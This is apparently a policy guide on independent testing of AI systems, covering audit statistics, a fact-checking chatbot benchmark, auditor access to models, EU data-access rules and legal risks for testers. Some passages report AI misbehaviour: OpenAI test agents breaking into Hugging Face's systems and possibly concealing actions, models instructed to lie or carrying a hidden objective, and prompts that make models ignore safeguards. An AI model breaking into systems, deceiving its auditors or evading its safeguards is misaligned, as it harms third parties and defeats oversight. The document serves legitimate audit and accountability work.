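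The checker approves 310 of the applications with German names (62%) and 270 of those with Turkish names (54%). The gap is 8 percentage points, but another 500 pairs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so here it runs from about 2 to 14 points. If the organisation repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the true gap could still be quite small or very large, and readers would not learn this from a headline that mentions only the 8 points.

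The calculation treats the two groups as unrelated, so it loses the precision that matching provides. The checker tends to approve strong applicants under both names and reject weak ones under both, so the informative pairs are those in which it approved only one name. Suppose it approved only the German name in 82 pairs and only the Turkish name in 42. The gap is still 8 points (40 out of 500), but the interval narrows to about 4 to 12 points. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two AI models on the same questions, noting that it adds precision without requiring more data.

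The organisation should have worked out the number of applications beforehand. Suppose it considers even a 4-point gap, 62% against 58%, worth reporting. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a gap if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. With unrelated groups, the number it needs in each is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.04² ≈ 2,350

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of applications needed. With 500 per group, the test would miss a true 4-point gap about three times in four. A small test that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a system is fair, although a company could easily present it as good evidence. Matched pairs would reduce the number required. The size of the reduction depends on how often the checker treats the two applications in a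 pair alike, which the organisation would have to estimate from a pilot.

All of this deals only with random error. If the checker rejects some applications because their invented addresses don't exist, a larger sample will make the result more precise but won't remove that error.

### False alarms and repeated prompts

Suppose the organisation also compares men with women, older with younger applicants, tenants with homeowners and so on, until it has made 20 independent comparisons, each at the 5% level. At least one false alarm is then more likely than not. If the organisation publishes only the comparison that produced it, readers cannot tell how many others it made.

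The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison in the plan and label the others as exploratory. Another is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so that the figure for each of the 20 must fall to 0.25% or below. In the invented example, the 8-point gap would arise by chance about 1% of the time under the simple calculation, which fails this stricter test, but only about 0.03% of the time under the paired calculation, which passes. Either way, the organisation should disclose all 20 results.

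Testers also give an authority more reason to believe their unfavourable results if they sometimes publish favourable ones. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives to popular chatbots and search engines. NPR reported in the headline that the chatbots "did surprisingly well".

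Repetition can also mislead testers into thinking they have more evidence than they do. Suppose they put 50 prompts to a chatbot ten times each and collect 500 answers. A chatbot that gets a prompt wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so the second answer adds less information than a new prompt would. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 500 answers are worth only:

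500 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 91 independent answers

If the chatbot was wrong in 20% of cases, the testers might report a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points when the true one is about 8. Asking each prompt a thousand times would barely help. With this much correlation between answers to the same prompt, 50 prompts can never provide more information than 100 independent answers, so the testers would need new prompts to get past that limit.

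Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored which questions shared a passage. For a mathematics test that asked the same 250 questions in ten languages, the correct standard error was almost twice the one that treated the translations as unrelated questions. Anyone who translates a set of questions for use in several countries can underestimate the standard error in the same way.

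Repeated answers are still worth collecting because they show how consistent a chatbot is and average out some of the randomness. In one example from Miller, asking each question four times halves the variance of the overall score, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds.

The usual margin-of-error formulas are also unreliable when a test has few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on them with fewer than a few hundred data points. Many civil society tests are far smaller. NewsGuard, for example, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). If a chatbot makes no errors on ten independent questions, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, as though the chatbot were perfect. An exact calculation allows a true error rate of up to about 31%.

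NIST analysed results from 22 leading AI models using statistical models that account for the difficulty of each question, and found that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A small charity would probably need a statistician to use it, but can deal with most of the problem more cheaply by writing more questions and repeating each one less.

### Full Fact's chatbot benchmark

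The benchmark Full Fact published in October 2026 illustrates these choices. It followed the trial that drew the objections from OpenAI and Google. In that trial, reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to the chatbots just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months. In one case, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. The count shows that such errors happen, and the list of examples is useful to anyone who wants to check them. But the count can't give an error rate, because Full Fact did not report how many questions it had asked, and several of the listed errors involve more than one model.

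In the second round of questions, after the fact check was online, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected their answers. Two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then gave the false answer that he was not the mayor. A tester who asked only once, before or after the fact checks were published, would have missed these changes.

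For the benchmark, Full Fact fixed its 22 questions in advance. They ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and Full Fact put them to five leading models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
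- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

Full Fact called the results mixed overall. None of the models repeated the central falsehood behind its more sensitive questions. They varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources, and in a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent. As the title *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* implies, whether a user got a correct answer could depend on the day. Full Fact considered outdated answers particularly serious when they concerned people's rights or entitlements, since someone who relies on an old figure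 may claim too little or miss a payment.

Outsiders can see that an answer changed but usually can't tell why. The chatbot may have generated a different answer at random, found a different web page or been updated. The cause makes no difference to the user, but it matters to an authority because a company can more easily fix a bad source than randomness inherent in the model.

Full Fact did much of what a good test requires. It published its questions, reference answers and full analysis, so readers can dispute individual scores. Repeating the test daily was the right way to find inconsistency, and few other tests have been repeated daily for as long.

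The design is much less suited to ranking the chatbots. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per model, but if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 43 independent answers. For two chatbots that are right about 80% of the time, a simple comparison could not reliably distinguish them unless their accuracy differed by roughly 17 percentage points. A paired comparison could detect smaller differences, but 22 questions are still a small sample of what people ask about British public life.

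Publishing the questions also means a company could now correct its chatbot's answers to those 22 without improving anything else. Full Fact plans further assessments over the next year and could guard against this by adding new questions each time and keeping some secret until it publishes the results. It has promised to publish the results in full, so it would eventually have to release the secret questions and write replacements.

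### A checklist for published tests

Few published tests are sound in every respect, and how much the flaws matter depends on how the authority intends to use the result. One well-documented false answer about a legal right may justify sending a company a question, but a fine for discrimination would need far stronger evidence.

Readers should first check how a test was done. The EBU and BBC published a methodology appendix with their test of AI assistants, covering the choice of questions, the versions of the assistants, the generation of responses, the journalists' reviews and the quality checks. DW, the German international broadcaster, reported that the shared method also allowed the participating broadcasters to assess 3,000 responses in the same way. If a published test has no such account, an authority should ask for one first.

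The following questions will expose most weak tests:

1. What harm did the testers suspect, and could the test have shown that they were wrong?
2. Did they measure the system against a law, the company's own claim or a benchmark, and is that standard appropriate?
3. Do the questions or profiles resemble real use, or did the testers design them to provoke failures?
4. Did they fix the scoring rules before seeing the results, and did more than one person apply them?
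5. Which product, version and settings did they test, on which dates, and would an ordinary user get the same?
6. How many different questions, people or pairs were there, leaving aside repeats?
7. Is there a margin of error, and does it allow for repeated or related questions?
8. How many comparisons did the testers make, and did they report all of them?
9. Are the prompts and answers available, so that someone else can run the test again?
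10. What did the company reply, and does its reply deal with the actual finding?

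## Getting enough access to the system

The consumer organisation in the invented loan test could show that the checker treated two names differently, but not why. It would need better access to find the cause, but companies often refuse such access, and outsiders have a legal right to it in only a few cases. Testers should know what each kind of access would add before they ask for more.

### What each level of access can show

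The lowest level of access is using the public app or website. The company can't easily dismiss the results as unrealistic, but typing questions by hand is slow.

Testers can use a programming interface to send thousands of prompts automatically, choose the settings and specify the model. Some interfaces also return the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, which indicate how close it came to answering differently. However, the interface may lack the consumer app's web search, hidden instructions and filters.

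A test of the model alone can miss faults in the product built on it. For example, a language model might rank CVs fairly when testers query it directly, while the recruitment program around it discards every CV with a gap in employment before it reaches the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on auditing how the parts of AI systems work together. It cites research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

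Access through an interface can also end without notice. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentinian financial technology start-up that discovered it had lost access to Anthropic's Claude. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. An uninvited tester would have no stronger claim to access than a customer like Belo.

Data donation is one of the few ways to catch a company that treats suspected testers differently from its customers. But users can donate only what they received, so a rejected job applicant can donate the rejection but not the other applicants' scores.

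Those scores are in the company's records, along with training data, design documents, complaints and the results of internal tests. Records can cover every user instead of a sample, and they can show what the company knew and when. They don't prove that the system behaves as described. Outsiders sometimes get only documentation, and Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a study of an algorithm at the Austrian employment service.

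The deepest level of access, called white-box access, lets testers see inside the model. A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. Testers can read these numbers and look for signs of why the model gave its answer. Anyone with enough computing power can do this for an open-weight model, which its developer has released for download. But testers cannot learn from the model's internals how a bank or an employer uses its answers.

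### Is black-box access enough?

Hartmann and colleagues' view that black-box access is insufficient follows *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. An auditor who sees a system's internals as well as its answers has more information to work with. In a later experiment, researchers hid an objective in a model. A team with access to the model's training data and weights (the numbers that determine its calculations) uncovered the objective, while a team with only the programming interface did not.

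Other researchers thought the necessary access depended on the question. Companies also have reasons to be wary of giving access, since researchers have extracted training data and copied a model's abilities even through ordinary interfaces.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access really adds. They varied three things together: how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. The auditor was a small neural network that they called a probe, and its size stood for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks:

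- **Estimating a fairness gap.** They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give a yes-or-no answer, on artificial data about two groups. Some treated the groups alike and others very differently. The probe learned from 1,155 classifiers with known gaps, and the final test was on 253 it had never seen.
- **Detecting manipulated answers.** A dishonest developer sometimes reported a classifier's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The probe had to spot the false reports from 1,500 classifiers.
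- **Detecting lies.** Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (another word for weights) had answered questions under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

In the first task, the error is the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true gap. In the other two, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

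| Task | Effect of more queries | Effect of more computing power | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 4 to 10 percentage points with larger probes | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Error falls by 1 to 3 points |
| Manipulated answers | Score improves up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect beyond the smallest probes | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
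| Lies | Score rises by about 0.17 without internals and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 with the most data | The first hidden layer visible adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less |

Seeing the model's internals added little to the fairness estimates because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers. An auditor mainly needs enough answers to measure it accurately. The organisation testing the loan checker would therefore measure the gap better with permission to send thousands more applications than with access to the model's internals.

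Access mattered most when the developer cheated. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it made or how large the probe was. Even when auditors could see every layer, their average score was mediocre, although that average includes auditors with very little data. Real testers can also compare what the company tells them with records donated by its customers, a check that the experiment left out.

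In the lie detection results, the gains from access levelled off quickly, with nearly all the benefit coming from the hidden layer closest to the output. More queries could partly make up for missing access. With 3,000 conversations and no internals, the probes scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. Adding one layer to the 3,000 conversations raised the score to 0.98. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over such trade-offs. A company worried about its secrets might reveal one layer but not all, or allow more queries instead.

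It would be hard to set a general exchange rate between access and data. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for the Mistral model but by only 0.08 for Gemma, so a rule based on Gemma could leave an auditor of Mistral with too little. The probes also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as when a model denies knowing something after the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. More access or data sometimes made the results worse, possibly because the probes had learned peculiarities of the training examples. An auditor with excellent access could therefore still wrongly conclude that a model is honest.

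These simulated audits can't prove how much access a real audit needs. The researchers knew the right answers and used them to train and score the probes, whereas a real auditor has to find those answers. An auditor testing a lender wouldn't have 1,155 similar systems with known gaps to practise on. The classifiers took only five inputs each, and the lies came from a standard set of examples. A better auditing method might also get more out of the same access. The experiment tested access to probabilities and hidden layers, so it doesn't show how much training data, documents or interviews would add.

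Still, they are a reason to narrow Casper and colleagues' conclusion. Black-box access can be enough to measure a gap between groups, but it looks much weaker when a company may be deceiving its auditor. Testers who ask for more access should say what question they want to answer and why they can't answer it from the system's outputs, because a general demand for openness is easier to refuse.

### The right to data under the Digital Services Act

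If a company refuses access, testers can sometimes rely on the law. The EU's strongest right of access is in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS put the number of such services at about 25 in a September talk, as reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). ChatGPT had recently become one of them. It counts as a search engine because it can search the web and the act has no category for AI services.

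Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Both are for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content, discrimination or harm to elections and children.

Article 40(12) covers data that is already publicly accessible, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which may offer a searchable library or a programming interface. The article expressly includes researchers at non-profit organisations, so a consumer or campaign group can use this provision if it is independent of commercial interests, discloses its funding, can protect the data and requests only the data it needs.

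Article 40(4) covers data that the company holds but does not publish, for instance on how it profiles users or flags content. Only "vetted researchers" can use it. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must meet the requirements above, publish their results free of charge and belong to a research organisation. The definition of a research organisation comes from EU copyright law and includes universities and other non-profit or public-interest bodies whose main goal is research. A research institute that campaigns might qualify, but most consumer organisations and newsrooms would not. Hartmann and colleagues had wanted the detailed rules to open platform data to non-governmental organisations and investigative journalists.

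Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises online platforms. The coordinator in the researcher's country can help assess the application, but the coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers don't have to be based in the EU.

This route depended on a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set the technical conditions and procedures. It took effect on 29 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* reported that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features.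 In mid-September, nearly 11 months after the rules took effect, Weller said that coordinators had not yet approved any applications.

Some of the delay may be due to early problems, but the procedure itself is demanding. Coordinators question applicants over several rounds, and a researcher who wants to compare three platforms has to submit three applications. Applicants must also meet formal data security standards, which is probably easier for a university than for a small institute.

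Researchers also have to specify data they have never seen. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described these as superficial so far. A researcher might guess that a platform keeps results from testing changes on some users, but not know what the platform measured. Even if an application succeeds, the data may arrive too late to test an AI feature that the company updates every few weeks. Weller recommended combining data obtained under Article 40 with other sources, including data donations and automated collection from websites.

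### Action against X, Meta and TikTok

The route to public data has also caused disputes, because platforms disagree about what counts as public and handle applications very differently. The Commission, which enforces these duties against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Researchers' access to data was one of the grounds, according to EUbusiness. Two years later the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for failing to give researchers access to public data.

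Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, put all fines under the act at €870 million. The online marketplaces AliExpress and Temu account for 86% of that total, and X's fine for nearly all the rest. X's fine also covered breaches unrelated to researchers.

In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta's Facebook and Instagram, as well as TikTok, may have made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Despite that title, these findings are allegations that the companies can still contest, and they carry no fine.

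Both cases still appear to be open on this point. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding, in response to concerns it had raised in October 2025. But *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* covers only the reporting of illegal content and complaints about moderation, and does not mention researchers.

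On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence on how the act has worked. Testers can use it to report trouble getting data. Scott reports that the review will also consider what role outside groups should play in enforcement.

### The gap in the AI Act

A researcher can request data about TikTok's recommendations but has no similar right to data about software that rejects job applicants. Hartmann and colleagues call this a regulatory gap, because the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no access to data. They propose amending the Act to give both groups access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. Authorities have rights to documents and, in some cases, source code, but those rights don't extend to outsiders.

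The Digital Services Act can't fill this gap because its application depends on audience size. A program that scores exams or sorts CVs can affect the prospects of thousands of people with far fewer than 45 million users. It may also have no public website where testers could try it, because only schools or employers buy it. The code of practice doesn't fill the gap either, because its outside evaluators test only the most advanced general-purpose models.

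A general right of access would raise the objection about trade secrets again, and the training data for hiring software may contain real applicants' personal details. Vetting researchers, as under Article 40(4), would reduce these risks, but the first year of that system suggests it could be very slow.

The fairness results from Goyal and colleagues suggest that a narrower right of access might bring much of the benefit. If the law let qualified testers send large numbers of invented applications to a high-risk system, they could measure differences between groups without seeing anyone's data. The provider would need to set up a way to receive these applications and might want to limit their number, since outsiders can use queries to copy a model. Testers would still need other information to find the cause of any difference, but they would have specific evidence to show an authority.

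### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Without a legal right to access, outsiders depend on what the company is willing to offer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues note that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. OpenAI nevertheless agreed to let two staff members of the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved.

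METR had just described the access a full investigation would need, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records the access the three investigators got.

| What a full investigation needs | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated; access to another that took part |
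| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days at OpenAI's offices |

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions before the investigation began. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the agents' actions and reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies would be effective. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in the week studied,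 but an authority could not use it to conclude that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report except the main terms of the investigation. METR's private report had contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that the report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions, but readers can't check this for themselves.

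The three investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. With more computing power of their own and a model from another developer, the investigators would have depended less on the company they were investigating.

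METR's relationship with OpenAI may also have affected the report. METR accepted no payment, so this was not an ordinary second-party audit, but its work depends on companies' cooperation. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

OpenAI was more open in some respects than the original terms required. The first visit was planned for two days, and the investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they described the limits of this material in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much more complete set. Testers in a similar position should tell the company in writing exactly what is missing and how it weakens their conclusions.

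Investigators should also get the developer to agree at the outset that they can publish the scope and conditions of their work, as METR did with OpenAI. Without that information, readers of a favourable report can't tell whether the investigators looked for a problem and found none or never had the chance to look.

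## Legal risks for testers and ways to protect them

METR investigated OpenAI by invitation. Uninvited testers usually have no agreement with a company except its terms of service, which often forbid the test. *Opening Black Boxes*, a 2022 report by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, identified contract, copyright and computer misuse law as obstacles to testing in the public interest. Some testers can't afford to go to court, so a letter from a company's lawyers may be enough to stop a legal test.

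### Terms of service and account bans

Testers who open an account accept the company's terms. If they break those terms, the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. Platforms commonly prohibit scraping, the automated copying of data from a website, and accounts under false names. AI companies often also restrict adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of popular AI systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in those systems.

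Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had shown that its image generator could imitate existing works. The suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds, and the company made it difficult to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

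Some researchers responded to legal uncertainty by studying milder problems or sharing their findings only with close contacts. The evidence comes from informal conversations among people in the field, so it can't show how common such caution is. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

The best-known lawsuit over terms of service is X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X sued in 2023, arguing that CCDH had broken X's terms by scraping and that the research had cost X millions of dollars in advertising revenue. The federal district court noted in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* that CCDH had accepted a ban on scraping when it opened an account in 2019.

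The court nevertheless dismissed the suit in March 2024. Judge Charles Breyer concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, noting that X had filed a similar suit against another watchdog, Media Matters. X replied on appeal that it was suing over "unlawful access to and scraping of X's data", not over the report, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. That is hard to reconcile with the damages it wants, because advertisers presumably reacted to the report's content, not to how CCDH collected the data. The appeal court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has not yet ruled, according to *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University that supports CCDH in the case.

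X also lost a 2024 case against Bright Data, a company that scraped the platform to sell the data. The court held that copyright law overrode X's contract claim. The law firm Skadden cautioned in *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) that X held only a non-exclusive licence to the content, which mattered to the ruling. A company that owns the material on its website might do better.

### Computer misuse law

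Breaking a contract is not normally a crime, but accessing a computer without authorisation usually is. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access "without authorization" and access that exceeds a person's authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. For years it was unclear whether a tester who broke a website's terms also broke this law.

Christian Sandvig and other researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination with fictitious profiles, and asked a court in advance whether breaching the sites' terms would be a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington decided that the breach alone would not make their research a crime. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. The ruling helps testers, but other courts don't have to follow it.

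A year later, the Supreme Court interpreted the same law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer in Georgia had looked up a number plate in an official database for money. The court ruled that his improper reason did not mean he had exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier such as a password. Testers who ignore an explicit ban therefore still face some risk.

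A tester who has not violated computer misuse law can still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022, an appeal court found that the analytics company hiQ Labs probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. The lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 against it.

EU law is somewhat clearer. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" that infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Under its recitals, which guide interpretation, a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. A European tester who invents a profile therefore faces much less legal risk than one who guesses a password, although national laws differ. The British Parliament included no defence for good-faith research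 in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and security researchers have long campaigned for one.

### Copyright and technical locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. One covers good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

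In the last triennial rulemaking, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI to look for bias and share their methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Department of Justice and some members of Congress also called for legal protection for AI research. The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. It considered section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies", according to Ritti's *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (2024).

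The reasons for the refusal were more helpful to testers than the result. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the Office's view, section 1201 does not cover several common techniques:

- using prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round a limit on how many requests a user can send in a given time

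The Center, which had campaigned for clearer protection, warns that this is not an exemption. Testers who break encryption to study bias may still be liable, and a technique that is lawful under section 1201 can breach the company's terms.

A new round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The exemption for security research should therefore continue. The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. Testers who need an exemption should check whether any of the ten classes would cover their work, because the next round will probably be three years away.

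### Personal data

Data donation can bring testers personal data about people who never agreed to take part. Facebook raised this objection in two disputes in 2021.

Researchers running the Ad Observatory at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It accused them of collecting data about people who had not installed the extension, and cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission.

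Both reasons were weak. A senior official at the commission wrote to Facebook that the order did not bar it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. The extension did collect data about outsiders, but these were advertisers who had paid to have their ads seen.

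AlgorithmWatch used a similar browser add-on with about 1,500 volunteers to study which posts Instagram favoured. Its early results suggested that pictures showing bare skin were more likely to appear in people's feeds. In May 2021, Facebook, which owns Instagram, accused the project of breaching its terms and EU data protection law. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted non-participants' data as soon as it arrived, but it ended the project in July because it did not want to risk a lawsuit against a far richer opponent. Facebook denied threatening to sue, and no court examined either side's argument.

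Facebook had good reason to worry about researchers in general. An academic's personality quiz had collected data on up to 87 million of its users, and the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. That justifies checking a project's code and data handling, but Facebook could have done this in both cases without shutting the projects down.

Testers also have legal duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must have a legal basis, collect no more than necessary and keep the data secure. Exemptions for journalism and research vary by country. In 2022, the Belgian data protection authority fined the non-profit EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and one of its researchers €1,200 over a study of political messages on Twitter. They had published raw data that linked identifiable accounts to political leanings. The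 case shows that a public interest purpose does not excuse careless publication of personal data.

### Confidential information and defamation

Trade secret law mainly threatens testers who obtain internal documents or reverse-engineer software. In 2013, Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to stop computer scientists from publishing a weakness in a car anti-theft system. They had analysed software of uncertain origin, and the judge thought the information in it was probably confidential. The paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed.

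The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive generally allows people to study or test a product on public sale, unless they have a valid duty not to. Companies could argue that their terms of service create such a duty. The directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

Defamation law applies to what testers publish, whatever method they used. In the United States, Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* for writing in a review that the sound of instruments from a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". A trial court sided with Bose, but the Supreme Court ruled for the publisher in 1984, nearly 14 years after the review, because Bose had not proved that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

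German courts look more closely at the test itself. In a 1975 case about ski bindings, the Federal Court of Justice held that a product tester has wide freedom, even if it gets some things wrong, as long as its test is neutral, competent and honestly aimed at a correct result. A dated plan and fixed scoring rules would therefore also help defend a test in court.

An EU directive adopted in 2024 lets courts dismiss lawsuits against public participation early if the claims are manifestly unfounded. It covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so a German company's lawsuit against a German charity over a purely domestic matter may fall outside it.

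### The US visa bans

Testers also face risks from governments. In December 2025, the United States imposed visa bans on five Europeans: Imran Ahmed, the British head of CCDH; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; two leaders of the German organisation HateAid; and the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. The US government accused them of working to censor speech or burden American technology companies with regulation, as Singh and Raymond reported in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (2026).

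The bans were mainly about work on online content, but such groups also test AI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026) cites the group's finding that X's chatbot Grok generated three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 depicting children.

Ahmed lives in Washington as a permanent resident, so he faced detention and deportation as well as a ban on entry. A judge temporarily blocked his detention, but another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed his suit on 8 September 2026. She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction. She kept his protection in place for five business days so he could appeal, and CCDH asked her to extend it.

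A broader challenge to the underlying policy has gone better. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include academics and journalists, sued in March 2026 over the policy, which also affects fact-checkers and content moderators. On 14 July, Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it discriminated by viewpoint, according to *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026), a statement from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition. The court clarified on 4 November that the suspension also covered a disputed paragraph of the policy, according to the docket published by the institute.

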